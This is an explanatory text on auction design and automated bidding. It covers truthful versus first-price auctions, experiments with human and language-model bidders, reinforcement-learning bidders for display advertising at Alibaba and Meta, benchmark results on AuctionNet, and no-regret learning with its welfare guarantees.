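Wrong beliefs can reduce a bidder's surplus. Suppose bidder A has a value of 1 in a first-price auction and believes that its rival's value never exceeds 0.5 and that the rival bids half its value. A then bids 0.25, expecting to win every time. If the rival's value is actually uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, A wins half the time and earns 0.375 on average. A would have earned 0.5 by bidding 0.5, so it loses a quarter of its possible surplus. In a second-price auction, A would lose nothing by making the same mistake, because it would bid 1 whatever it believed.

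Defenders of optimal bidding treat missing information as a reason to use truthful rules, which spare a bidder from reasoning about its rivals. Even in a first-price auction, all a bidder needs to know about its rivals is the distribution of their highest bid, which it can estimate from past auctions if that distribution stays roughly the same. If the rivals are also learning, the distribution will change, though the bidders may still reach an equilibrium.

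The information argument also makes the hardness results more relevant. The 2021 result on subjective beliefs applies when bidders disagree about the distributions. Economists can set it aside by assuming that all bidders agree, but bidders who know little about one another probably don't.

### When the value itself is costly to find

In a truthful auction, a bidder only has to report its value, but that value can be hard to compute. Parkes (2004), in *On Learnable Mechanism Design*, gives the example of a participant that has to solve a difficult optimization problem to evaluate each outcome, when the number of outcomes grows exponentially. A delivery company bidding for routes, for instance, would have to re-plan its fleet for each combination it might win, and 20 routes have more than a million combinations.

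Computational demands limit the usefulness of truthful auctions for several items. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism makes such auctions truthful by charging each bidder the loss that its presence causes to the others. In principle, this removes the problem of choosing bids in many auctions at once. But bidders have to report a value for every combination of items, and the auctioneer has to find the best allocation among all the possible ones.

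Parkes notes that the revelation principle holds with "computational concerns aside". In the direct mechanism, where bidders just report their values, the designer has to compute every bidder's equilibrium strategy, so a hard computation moves from the bidders to the designer but doesn't go away. Under the principle, two auctions with the same allocation and payments are also equivalent, even if one makes bidders do far more work to learn their values.

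Suppose a firm knows that a machine is worth between $60,000 and $100,000 to it, with every amount equally likely, and a consultant would charge $1,000 to determine the exact value. The highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere from zero to $100,000.

- **Sealed second-price auction.** Without the report, the firm's best bid is the average value, $80,000, which earns $32,000 on average. With the report it would earn $32,667 before the fee. The report adds $667 and costs $1,000, so the firm should not buy it.
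- **Ascending auction.** The price rises until only one bidder remains. In 60% of cases the rival drops out before $60,000, and the firm wins without needing to know its exact value. It can wait and call the consultant only if the price reaches $60,000. The average fee is then $400, and the report still adds $667.

The two auctions would have the same result if the firm already knew its value. When it does not, the ascending auction lets it make a better decision at a lower cost. Parkes argues more generally that a bidder in an ascending auction can often act on upper and lower bounds for its value.

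Designers can reduce the problem by choosing auctions that require less information from bidders. The problem is also less pressing in online advertising, where platforms estimate the value of each ad by machine and one more estimate takes little computation. It matters most in large, infrequent sales of complicated goods, where bidders evaluate each lot themselves.

### How people bid

In laboratory experiments, many people fail to bid optimally even in truthful auctions, where the best choice is simply to bid their value. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the published results. In a 2017 study by Shengwu Li, about half of the bids in second-price auctions were truthful and about 40% were too high. John Kagel and Dan Levin had found overbidding in 1993.

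To compare auction formats, Shah and colleagues measured the average gap between actual and theoretical bids, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. In experiments with private values, the gap was 5.6% for second-price auctions and 24.8% for first-price auctions. Most of the original studies report only averages, so they reconstructed the individual bids by fitting a statistical model. They treat the ranking of the formats as reliable and the exact percentages as rough.

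People do much better when the same second-price rule is run as an ascending clock, in which the price rises and each bidder decides when to leave. Li explains this with the idea of an obviously strategy-proof mechanism. In such a mechanism, at any point where a bidder could first depart from the honest strategy, the worst outcome from staying honest is at least as good as the best outcome from departing.

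A sealed second-price auction fails this test. Suppose A's value is 1. An honest bid of 1 could earn nothing, because the rival might also bid 1, while a bid of 0.8 could earn 1, because the rival might bid zero. To see that honesty is best, A has to compare the two bids separately for each possible rival bid. An ascending clock auction passes the test. Leaving at a price of 0.8 earns nothing for certain, while staying until the price reaches 1 never loses money. Staying past 1 can only lose money or earn nothing.

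People also make mistakes outside the laboratory, where the stakes are high. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) cites evidence from the system that assigns new doctors to American hospitals. Applicants do best by ranking hospitals honestly, but a 2018 study found that a nontrivial fraction submitted rankings that did not match their preferences.

### How language models bid

Evidence about human bidders matters less where software places the bids, but some of that software may soon be a general-purpose language model. Zhu and colleagues ran auctions with three bidders, all of them language models, and gave each a whole-number value between 0 and 49. In the sealed format, each model submitted one bid. In the clock format, the price rose in steps of $0.50, and at each step the model chose to stay or leave without learning whether the others had left. The table shows the average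 difference between bid and value, in dollars.

| Model | Sealed second-price | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

All four models bid too low on average, whereas people tend to bid too high, and all four did better in the clock format. A prompt that laid out the possible payoffs roughly halved the errors in the sealed format. Prompts that told models to form beliefs about their opponents made their play worse overall in the auctions and a similar experiment on assigning students to schools. That fits the case for truthful rules, under which bidders don't need to think about their rivals and can only lose by doing it badly.

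The researchers deliberately chose models that still made enough mistakes to study. They report that more capable models already bid close to their values. Shah and colleagues similarly found that GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly as theory predicts in auctions with private values. These included first-price auctions, where it had to bid below its value by the right amount. GPT-4o made larger errors than people in five of the seven formats tested.

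GPT-5-mini was less reliable when the item had the same unknown value for everyone and each bidder saw only a noisy estimate of it. The winner in such an auction tends to be the bidder whose estimate was furthest above the truth, so a bidder who ignores this pays too much, a problem economists call the winner's curse. All five models that Shah and colleagues tested, including GPT-5-mini, suffered more from it in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, as people do.

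## Learning to bid as a reinforcement-learning problem

A bidder that cannot compute an equilibrium can still learn which bids are profitable. Researchers who train bidding agents usually take the market as given, treating the highest rival bid in each auction as a random price instead of having the agent reason about what its rivals know or want. Finding the best policy then means solving a Markov decision process (MDP). If the rivals are also learning, a policy trained on past prices may become outdated.

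### Trucks without fuel

This approach goes back at least to 1999, when Boutilier, Goldszmidt and Sabata, in *Sequential Auctions for the Allocation of Resources with Complementarities*, studied a buyer who needs several resources and has to bid for them one auction at a time. Auction theory explains how to turn an item's value into a bid, but a truck, for example, is worthless without fuel or drivers, so the buyer has no standalone value on which to base a bid.

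The buyer solves the MDP by working backward from the last auction. *Continuous Value Function Approximation for Sequential Bidding Policies*, a companion paper from the same year, gives the details. The state is the buyer's current resources and remaining money. The action is a bid in a sealed first-price auction. If the bid beats the highest rival bid, whose distribution the buyer has estimated, the buyer pays its bid and adds the item to its holdings. The only reward comes at the end and equals the value of the best complete bundle the buyer holds plus the value of its remaining money.

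Suppose a firm values a truck and fuel together at 10 and either one alone at nothing. The truck is sold first. The highest rival bid is 1 or 2 for the truck and 1 or 5 for the fuel, with equal probability, and the firm wins ties. If the firm owns the truck, it should bid 5 for the fuel, because that bid wins for certain and earns 5, while a bid of 1 wins half the time and earns 4.5 on average. Without the truck it should bid nothing. The firm can therefore value the truck at 5 in the first auction. It should bid 2 there, for an expected surplus of 3 over both auctions. The price it pays for the truck should not change its bid for the fuel.

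The method is exact but needs a lot of computation. A buyer who starts with $10,000 and bids in whole dollars could have about 10,000 different amounts left for every set of holdings, with up to 10,000 bids to compare at each amount. The companion paper reduces the work by computing values at only a few amounts and using linear interpolation between them.

Boutilier and colleagues took prices as given because they thought equilibrium bidding would require too much computation and knowledge of rivals. Instead, they expected buyers to revise their price estimates from round to round.

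### A bid for every ad

Online display advertising has no trucks or fuel, but a budget links the auctions in a similar way. The advertiser bids for one impression at a time, meaning one showing of its ad to one visitor. Cai, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *Real-Time Bidding by Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising*, modeled a campaign that has a fixed budget and a fixed number of second-price auctions, and that aims for as many clicks as possible. Their MDP has four parts:

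- **State.** The number of auctions left, t; the budget left, b; and the features x of the impression on offer, such as the visitor's city, the day of the week and the website.
- **Action.** A bid z, which is a whole number from 0 to b.
- **Transition.** The market price p is the highest rival bid, and m(p, x) is its probability for an impression with features x. If z is at least p, the bidder wins and pays p, so the budget falls to b − p. Otherwise the budget stays at b. Either way one fewer auction remains, and the next impression's features are a fresh random draw.
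- **Reward.** The predicted probability of a click, θ(x), if the bidder wins, and zero if it loses. Later clicks count as much as early ones.

Let V(t, b) be the expected number of clicks from t auctions and a budget of b under the best policy, averaged over the impressions that might come up. When an impression with features x arrives, the best policy satisfies the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

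V(t, b, x) = the maximum over z of [ the sum over p ≤ z of m(p, x) × (θ(x) + V(t − 1, b − p)) + the sum over p > z of m(p, x) × V(t − 1, b) ].

The first sum covers prices at which the bidder wins, and the second covers prices at which it loses. With no auctions left, the value is zero, so a computer can start there and work backward.

A rearrangement gives a simpler rule for the bid. Winning at price p instead of losing changes the expected total by

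θ(x) + V(t − 1, b − p) − V(t − 1, b).

The gain from winning an impression at price p is the chance of a click now minus the clicks that the same money would have bought later. This gain falls as p rises, so the best bid is the highest affordable price at which it is zero or more. The best bid does not depend on the price distribution for the current impression, much as in Vickrey's argument for truthful bidding. The bidder needs price forecasts only to work out what its money could buy later.

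### Two auctions worked through

Suppose a campaign has two auctions left and a budget of 2. In each auction, the market price is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and the impression is equally likely to be weak, with a click chance of 0.1, or strong, with a click chance of 0.5. The bidder sees whether the impression is weak or strong before it bids.

In the last auction there is nothing to save for, so the bidder bids its whole remaining budget. With 2 left, it wins at either price and expects 0.3 clicks, the average of 0.1 and 0.5. With 1 left, it wins half the time and expects 0.15 clicks, and with nothing left it expects none.

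The table gives the expected clicks over both auctions for each bid in the first one.

| Bid in the first auction | Weak impression | Strong impression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.275 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.175 | 0.575 |

For example, if the bidder bids 2 on a strong impression and the price is 1, it expects 0.5 clicks now and 0.15 from the remaining unit of budget. If the price is 2, it expects only the 0.5 clicks. The average over the two prices is 0.575.

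The best policy bids 0 on a weak impression and 2 on a strong one, and wins an average of (0.3 + 0.575)/2 = 0.4375 clicks. Always bidding 2 wins an average of 0.375. The rule from the rearranged equation gives the same bids as the best policy. Buying a weak impression at a price of 1 gains 0.1 clicks but lowers the expected clicks from the last auction by 0.15, so the bidder should not buy it even at the lower price. Buying a strong impression at a price of 2 gains 0.5 clicks and lowers the expected clicks from the last auction by 0.3, so the bidder should buy it at either price.

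### What Cai and colleagues found

A real bidder does not know the probabilities in this example and has to estimate them. Cai and colleagues predicted clicks from past impressions and estimated the price distribution from past auctions. An advertiser learns the market price only when it wins, so they had to correct the price estimate for the auctions it lost. They then filled in a table of V for every number of auctions and every budget.

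To keep the table manageable, they assumed that the price does not depend on the impression and used the average click chance for future auctions. The future is then valued as though the bidder had to choose each later bid before seeing the impression. In the worked example, with two auctions left and a budget of 2, the shortcut would give a value of 0.375 instead of 0.4375. The first bid would still be right, because it depends only on the values for the last auction.

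Even the simplified table grows with the number of auctions times the budget. A medium-sized campaign could enter 100,000 auctions in ten minutes, which made the table too large to compute exactly. Cai and colleagues computed a smaller table, trained a neural network to imitate it, and treated a long campaign like a shorter one with the same budget per auction. Without that last step, the network bid worse than the standard method when budgets were large.

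The standard method at the time was linear bidding, which multiplies the chance of a click by a fixed factor tuned on past data. On logs from two Chinese advertising companies, the new method won 16.7% more clicks than linear bidding for iPinYou and 7.4% more for YOYI when the budget was an eighth of what buying every impression would have cost at average past prices. At other budgets, the gains ranged from 6.6% to 22.4% on iPinYou and from 1.7% to 3.9% on YOYI. The 16.7% is an average over nine campaigns, one of which gained 85%, while the other eight gained about 8% on average. In a live test on five campaigns over four days in July 2016, the new method won 44.7% more clicks than linear bidding with the same budget.

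These results are dated because the pacing software that platforms use today continually adjusts the factor, whereas a fixed factor cannot respond when a campaign spends too fast or too slowly. The gains measure how much a bidder could benefit from planning its spending, compared with not planning it.

### Learning to adjust one number

Cai and colleagues' method is model-based: it first estimates how prices and clicks behave, then computes the best policy for that estimate. If the market changes, the estimate and the policy are both wrong. Model-free reinforcement learning skips the estimate and improves the policy directly from experience. Rawat notes that exact computation, when feasible, converges faster than learning from samples and generally matches or beats it, so the model-free approach is most useful where exact computation is infeasible.

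Wu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Budget Constrained Bidding by Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising*, applied reinforcement learning to bidding at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. To maximize clicks under a budget, the optimal bidder divides every impression's value by the same number. The agent learns to keep that number close to its best value during the day, rather than learning a bid for each impression.

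The agent acts every 15 minutes. It observes the time, the remaining budget, how many adjustments it has left, how fast it is spending, the average cost of the impressions it has won, the share of auctions it has won, and the value it won in the last interval. It then changes the number by −8%, −3%, −1%, 0%, 1%, 3% or 8%. A neural network estimates the total future reward of each action in the current state, and the agent usually takes the one with the highest estimate. It occasionally acts at random to gather data on other choices.

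The natural reward is the value won in each interval, but Wu and colleagues found that it misled the agent. Bidding more always wins more in the next 15 minutes, and the harm appears only hours later, when the budget has run out. The agent learned to spend early, so it seldom reached the states where it would have discovered the benefit of waiting. It achieved only 41.8% of the best result possible in hindsight.

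Their solution was to set the reward for taking an action in a state to the highest total value of any day so far on which the agent took that action in that state. A second neural network estimates this figure, because storing it for every state-action pair would take too much space. In the same comparison, the agent trained with this reward reached 89.3% of the best possible result. Wu and colleagues prove that the new reward leads to the same best policy as the original if every day starts in the same state and the market responds to each action in a fully predictable way. Real auctions are less predictable, so an action can receive a high reward because of one lucky day.

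On ten days of data from a large e-commerce platform, covering 500 campaigns in the test, the methods reached these average shares of the best possible result:

| Method | Share of the best result in hindsight |
|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' agent | 92.4% |
| Rule that lowers bids when spending runs ahead of schedule | 80.7% |
| Cai and colleagues' method | 79.1% |
| Fixed number all day | 52.6% |

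Most of the advantage came from campaigns whose market had changed. Wu and colleagues' agent and Cai and colleagues' method did about equally well when the best number was nearly the same as the day before. When the previous day's number was more than 80% too low, the agent still reached 87.8%, while Cai and colleagues' method reached only 43.0%.

The comparison on the public iPinYou data was much closer. The agent won 1,602 clicks, 4.3% more than the 1,536 won by Cai and colleagues' method. Two of the nine campaigns accounted for 61 of the 66 extra clicks. The agent tended to do worse where click predictions were poor, since its bids are always proportional to those predictions.

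### Why Meta trains on logs

An agent that learns by trial and error in a live auction makes its errors with advertisers' money. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies*, Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues (2023) describe how Meta dealt with this problem. They write that at Meta's scale even a slightly worse policy could lose millions of dollars within hours. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 5% to the bids of Meta's existing software, performance fell by about 0.5%. They considered this close to the largest drop they could accept for two weeks, even on a small share of traffic.

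They therefore used offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed log of past decisions. The procedure had four steps.

1. Meta's existing software ran with the 5% noise and recorded about 200,000 week-long campaigns, or 1.2 billion decisions at one per minute.
2. A neural network called the critic learned to predict how much value a campaign would go on to collect, given its state and its current bid.
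3. Training adjusted the existing bidding formula toward bids that the critic rated more highly. The formula has a couple dozen parameters.
4. The engineers deployed the formula with its new parameters and threw the neural networks away.

The last step kept the software easy to explain to advertisers, who do not want a system they can't understand to spend their money.

The critic in step 2 can be badly wrong about bids that rarely appear in the log. Some of its estimates will be too high, and step 3 then moves the policy toward those bids. Conservative Q-learning, which the researchers adapted, counters this with a penalty that lowers the critic's estimates for bids the old policy was unlikely to make. In Meta's simulator, a weak penalty led to unstable training and sudden drops in performance, and a strong one left the policy almost unchanged. An intermediate penalty gave a steady gain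 of more than 0.5%.

In two live tests of one week and about 50 billion impressions each, the new parameters improved Meta's main performance measure by 0.17% and 0.16%, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.05% to 0.3% and 0.03% to 0.27%. These gains are much smaller than the 44.7% of 2016, but the baseline was much stronger because Meta had already tuned the old formula carefully. Small gains also matter at this scale. If the noisy software ran on a tenth of all traffic for two weeks, a 0.17% improvement across the platform would make up for the loss in less than a week.

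### Models that generate a whole campaign

The critic at Meta and the network at Alibaba both evaluate one decision at a time by predicting the total future reward. That is hard when a campaign has many steps, because the harm from a morning bid may not appear until the evening. Since about 2021, researchers have also tried generative models, which learn the patterns of entire campaigns and then produce one that resembles the successful ones.

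A Decision Transformer uses the same kind of neural network as language models. It reads a campaign as a repeating sequence of three items (the value still to be won, the state and the action) and learns to predict the next action. To bid with it, engineers set the value still to be won to a high figure, and the model outputs the bid factor that tended to accompany such results in the log.

Diffusion planners generate the plan for a whole campaign at once. DiffBid (2024) was the first for auto-bidding. Yao, Hu and colleagues explain how such a planner works in *Iterative Scarcity-Guided Exploration* (2026). During training, a neural network learns to remove random noise that has been added to recorded sequences of campaign states. To make a new plan, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided toward sequences that earned a high total reward. The plan is a path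 for the campaign's state, such as its remaining budget, over the whole day. A second model then works out the bid factor that would take the campaign from its current state to the next one on the path.

Generative models have a weakness that *DRIVE* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the "average action" trap. If some past campaigns did well with high bids and others did well with low bids in similar situations, a model trained to minimize its average error will predict a bid in the middle, which may be too low to win good impressions and too high to save money. In the paper's sample of 2,000 states, 17.6% had more than one peak in the estimated value of different bids. In those states, a Decision Transformer's bid fell outside the best fifth of possible bids 54.7% of the time, compared with 38.2% in states with a single peak.

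The DRIVE system separates proposing bids from choosing among them. A Transformer predicts several clusters of plausible bids instead of one average, and DRIVE draws candidates from these clusters. It also looks up similar states in the log and adds the bids that led to the best results there. A critic then rates all the candidates, and DRIVE uses the one with the highest rating.

### AuctionNet and the results of 2026

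Bidding researchers long lacked a common test because platforms rarely release their auction data. *AuctionNet* (Su, Huo and colleagues, 2024) provides a simulated market based on Alibaba's advertising platform. A generative model trained on real traffic produces the impressions, and 48 software agents of several kinds compete for them in 48 time steps per period, under a second-price rule adapted to pages with more than one advertising slot. The simulator comes with a log of 10 million impressions and more than 500 million auction records. More than 1,500 teams used it in a four-month competition at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference.

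The simulator's predictions of each impression's value are exact, a simplification that favors bidding software because real platforms work with estimates.

Su and colleagues compared several standard methods without adapting any of them to bidding. Online linear programming did best, beating offline reinforcement learning and the Decision Transformer. It repeatedly picks the impressions with the most value per unit of cost until the budget is spent. The pacing formula uses the same reasoning, so the result supports researchers who would rather compute bids than learn them. However, Su and colleagues point out that versions of the learning methods designed for bidding do considerably better.

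Cui and colleagues compared DRIVE with nine other learning methods. The table shows the average value won at five budget levels for DRIVE and four of the others, on the main AuctionNet data and on a version in which rewards are rare.

| Method | Main data | Rare rewards |
|---|---|---|
| DRIVE | 386.6 | 36.08 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 378.4 | 36.06 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 357.6 | 35.02 |
| Decision Transformer | 357.2 | 30.62 |
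| DiffBid | 275.2 | 23.8 |

DRIVE came first on the main data, but only about 2% ahead of conservative Q-learning, an algorithm from 2020. The two were practically equal on the data with rare rewards. DiffBid's weak results suggest that planning a whole campaign does not by itself beat judging one decision at a time. It may also be too slow. When Cui and colleagues replaced the part of their system that proposes bids with a diffusion model, each decision took 223 milliseconds instead of 11, and the value won changed little.

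In *Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling*, Yang, Zuo and Kim (2026) train a model to predict the market instead of the bid. Their Transformer reads a campaign's history and forecasts the remaining traffic, along with two curves that show how cost and value would change with the bid factor. A short calculation then uses these forecasts to choose the factor. Suppose a factor of 1.2 would use up exactly the remaining budget, but any factor above 0.9 would push the average cost per sale over the advertiser's target. The software bids 0.9 times each impression's value, then repeats the forecast at the next step. This method scored 7.8% higher than the strongest other method they tested on AuctionNet.

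This approach returns to the model-based idea of Cai and colleagues, with a neural network in place of the price table. It also makes failures easier to trace, because a campaign exceeds its target only when a specific forecast is wrong. Yang and colleagues prove that the violation grows at most in proportion to the forecast error.

The scores in the two papers can't be combined into a single ranking because the figures for DRIVE count the value won without regard to any target cost, while Yang and colleagues' score includes such a target.

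### What a log cannot show

The main objection to learning from logs is that they contain only the results of bids the old policy made. If a campaign always used a bid factor between 0.9 and 1.1, its log has no direct evidence about a factor of 1.5. A learned policy could improve a little on the old one by choosing the better factors in the log, but it would have to extrapolate to any others.

Meta responded by deliberately adding noise and penalizing unfamiliar bids. Both limit how far the new policy can move from the original. Korenkevych and colleagues acknowledge that offline training can reliably improve a policy only if the result stays close to the original, and the size of their live gains is consistent with this limit.

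The objection is weaker when the bidder's software belongs to the platform that runs the auctions. An outside advertiser does not learn the price of an auction it lost, but the platform records every bid, so in a second-price auction it can calculate whether any other bid would have won and at what price. Wu and colleagues could compute the best result in hindsight because their data included the auctions that each campaign lost. But this calculation holds the rivals' bids fixed. If a campaign had bid more, its rivals would have won less and kept more of their budgets for later auctions.

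Yang and colleagues reply that ordinary logs already contain enough variation, because pacing software adjusts bid factors all day, advertisers differ, and platforms constantly run experiments. They add that their model only has to predict well in the situations where it will be used, not recover the true effect of every possible factor.

This reply has a gap, because the variation in a log is not random. Pacing software raises a campaign's bid factor when spending falls behind, often because competition has increased. The log would then show high factors together with few wins, and a model could wrongly infer that bidding more brings few extra wins. Yang and colleagues' model accounts for the campaign's history, but this corrects the problem only if that history reflects the change in competition. Rawat describes this as a familiar difficulty in econometrics, where people's choices often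 depend on unrecorded factors that also affect the outcome. Reinforcement-learning researchers have usually avoided it by generating their own data in simulators.

Yao and colleagues studied how a planner could outperform the poor campaigns in its training log. To imitate a new advertiser with a short and mediocre history, they kept only AuctionNet campaigns whose results fell between the 10th and 30th percentiles. A diffusion planner trained on these scored 65.3, where the score is the value won, reduced if the campaign exceeds its target cost. Training the planner repeatedly on its own output raised the score to 77.8 after three rounds, with almost no gain in the last. Outside the range of the log, information about which changes would improve the result became too weak to guide the planner.

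The researchers added a second signal for unfamiliarity. Another model learns to reconstruct known plans, and a plan that it reconstructs badly is treated as unlike the data so far. The planner then generates plans that are unfamiliar and likely to earn a lot, and adds them to its training data. After three rounds the score was 108.4, compared with 102.0 for the same planner trained on the full log. Only 0.1% of the exploratory campaigns in the first round were worse than the 10th percentile of ordinary campaigns, against 4.7% when the researchers added noise to the bids instead.

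These results come from a simulator, where bad plans lose no real money. The method also assumes that better plans lie just beyond the known ones, and Yao and colleagues expect it to help less when a policy is already close to optimal.

Simulators can also overstate a gain. At Meta, the improvement was more than 0.5% in simulation and about 0.17% in live auctions. Korenkevych and colleagues could evaluate a new policy on real traffic only with a live test, so they could not try several versions and keep the best. They used the simulator to find training settings under which almost any version would be an improvement, then tested one version live.

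## Designing for bidders who only avoid regret

A seller usually can't see how its bidders choose their bids. One may run pacing software, another a neural network trained on old campaigns, and a third may change its bids by hand. Some researchers therefore assume only that bidders avoid hindsight regret, an assumption that covers both optimal bidders and much simpler software.

Roughgarden and colleagues consider it more realistic to assume that bidders avoid regret than that they play an equilibrium when each auction is worth little. A bidder in such an auction has little reason to study its rivals in advance and can experiment instead.

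### An algorithm that avoids hindsight regret

Hartline shows that a bidder who always uses the bid that has earned the most so far can end up with nothing. Suppose there are two possible bids, and in every round the one with the higher total so far earns 0 and the other earns 1. The bidder never earns anything, although using either bid throughout would have earned 1 in about half the rounds. Any rule without randomness has the same weakness, because an opponent who can predict the next bid can make it earn 0.

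The exponential-weights algorithm solves this by choosing bids at random, with better odds for bids that have done well:

1. For each possible bid, add up what it would have earned in all past rounds. Call this total U.
2. Give the bid a weight of (1 + ε) to the power U/h, where h is the highest payoff possible in one round and ε is the learning rate.
3. Choose a bid at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

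In the earlier example of four first-price auctions, A's value is 1 and the rival bids 0.5, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. Here A can bid only 0.5 or 0.3. With h = 1 and ε = 1, each bid's weight is 2 to the power U. In the first round, a bid of 0.5 would have earned 0.5 and a bid of 0.3 nothing, so the weights become 1.41 and 1, and A bids 0.5 in the second round with probability 59%.

| Round | Rival's bid | Chance that A bids 0.5 | Chance that A bids 0.3 | A's expected surplus |
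|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 59% | 41% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 55% | 45% | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 64% | 36% | 0.57 |

A expects to earn 1.68 in total. Always bidding 0.5 would have earned 2, so A's expected hindsight regret is 0.32, or 0.08 per round.

With k possible bids and n rounds, a learning rate of √(ln k / n) keeps expected hindsight regret per round at or below 2h√(ln k / n), whatever the rivals do. For 100 possible bids and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.043 when h is 1. Doubling the number of possible bids raises the bound only slightly, and quadrupling the number of rounds halves it.

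The first step requires the learner to know what every other bid would have earned. A bidder who sees only its own result can still learn by trying every bid now and then and dividing each payoff by the probability with which it chose that bid. A bid with a 10% chance of being chosen that earns 0.5 counts as 5 when the learner uses it and as 0 otherwise, which averages out to 0.5. According to the best bound Hartline gives for this kind of algorithm, the bidder with 100 possible bids would need about 1.7 million rounds instead of 10,000 for the same guarantee.

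### Mean-based learners and swap regret

Exponential weights belongs to a family that Hartline calls mean-based. If a bid's average payoff so far is worse than the best bid's by more than a small amount γ, a mean-based learner uses it with probability at most γ. The learner evaluates each bid on its whole history, so it can be slow to respond to a change. If 0.5 was the best bid by a wide margin for 1,000 rounds, the learner will keep bidding 0.5 long after another bid has become better, and a seller who knows this may be able to exploit it.

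Algorithms with low swap regret compare each bid with the alternatives only over the rounds in which they used it. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2007 how to build such an algorithm from ordinary no-regret learners. Their algorithm runs one learner for each possible bid. The learner for 0.5 searches for a better bid for the rounds in which the algorithm bids 0.5. The algorithm sets its probabilities so that it is as likely to use the learner for 0.5 as it is to bid 0.5.

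The extra protection takes more rounds to achieve. Hartline's bound for swap regret is 2h√(k ln k / n) per round. With k = 100 bids and n = 10,000 rounds, that is 0.43h, ten times the bound for hindsight regret.

### What learning leads to on average

Bids chosen by learning algorithms need not settle down, but their long-run averages have a structure that economists already knew. It can be described using a mediator who draws a set of bids from a known distribution and privately recommends to each bidder its own bid.

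- The distribution is a **coarse correlated equilibrium** if no bidder gains by deciding, before it hears the recommendation, to use one fixed bid instead.
- It is a **correlated equilibrium** if no bidder gains by changing its bid after it hears the recommendation.

If bidders learn over repeated rounds, the mediator can pick a past round at random and recommend the bids from that round. On average, a bidder who follows the advice earns its average payoff from those rounds, and a bidder who ignores it and makes a fixed bid earns what that bid would have averaged. The record of play is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium exactly when no bidder has hindsight regret, and a correlated equilibrium exactly when no bidder has swap regret. Both are easy to compute by linear programming, unlike Nash equilibria in general.

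An example from Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, makes the difference concrete. In a repeated first-price auction, a strong bidder has value 2 and a weak bidder has value 1, and both know this. In an ordinary equilibrium the strong bidder always wins and pays at least 1. Now suppose play looks like this over many rounds, with the loser always bidding just below the winner:

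| Share of rounds | Winner | Price (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | weak bidder | 0 |
| 2% | weak bidder | 0.1 |
| 3% | strong bidder | 0.5 |
| 11% | strong bidder | 0.8 |
| 19% | strong bidder | 0.9 |
| 63% | strong bidder | 1 |

The weak bidder earns 0.038 per round on average, and no fixed bid would have earned it more than 0.037. The strong bidder earns 1.016, and its best fixed bid, 1, would have earned it 1. Neither has hindsight regret, although the seller collects only 0.906 on average. The strong bidder has swap regret, because in the rounds where it bids 0 it could have bid slightly more and won the item for almost nothing. The distribution of bids in the table is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium.

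### A guarantee on welfare

Welfare in that example is 98% of the maximum, since the item goes to the weak bidder in only 4% of rounds. Roughgarden and colleagues set out a short proof that no-regret learners in a first-price auction can never do very badly on this measure. Suppose bidder A has the highest value, v, and let p be the price in a given round.

1. A could have bid v/2 in every round. If that bid wins, A earns v/2. If it loses, some rival bid at least v/2, so p was at least v/2. In both cases A earns at least v/2 − p.
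2. A has no hindsight regret, so its actual average surplus is at least v/2 minus the average price.
3. The other bidders could have bid zero throughout, so their average surpluses are not negative.
4. Welfare equals the bidders' surpluses plus the seller's revenue, and the revenue is the average price. The price cancels, and average welfare is at least v/2.

If A's value is 1 and the only rival's is 0.2, average welfare of at least 0.5 means that A wins at least 37.5% of the rounds. If the bidders still have some hindsight regret, the welfare guarantee falls by the sum of their regrets per round.

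The proof requires no knowledge of the bidders' algorithms, their beliefs or any distribution of values. *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2012) improved the bound to 1 − 1/e, about 63%, by comparing A's results with those of a random bid b instead of a bid of v/2. The bid b is drawn between 0 and (1 − 1/e) × v, with density 1/(v − b). Against a highest rival bid of r, A's expected surplus from this bid is the integral of (v − b) × 1/(v − b) from r to (1 − 1/e) × v, which is (1 − 1/e) × v − r. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

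Feldman and colleagues found that welfare can fall as low as 63% of its maximum only if some bidder bids above its value. If no bidder does, the worst case is about 81%. In a correlated equilibrium, a bidder with the highest value always wins, so welfare is at its maximum.

The second-price auction has no comparable guarantee, even though it is truthful. Suppose A's value is 1 and B's is 0.1, and B always bids 2 while A always bids 0. B wins every round and pays nothing. A could win only by paying 2, so neither bidder has hindsight regret, or even swap regret, yet welfare is a tenth of the maximum. Syrgkanis and Tardos's results for the second-price auction therefore require that bidders do not bid above their values. In a first-price auction, B would pay its own bid of 2 and soon accumulate regret.

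The 63% guarantee also holds when many items are sold at the same time in separate first-price auctions, as long as owning one item never makes another more valuable to a bidder, the way owning a truck makes fuel more valuable. But bidders then have to avoid hindsight regret over whole combinations of bids, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of items. *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) cites a proof that no efficient algorithm can avoid this regret in general. Low hindsight regret is therefore easy to achieve with one item, but assuming it with many can be as unrealistic as assuming equilibrium.

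### Budgets and return targets

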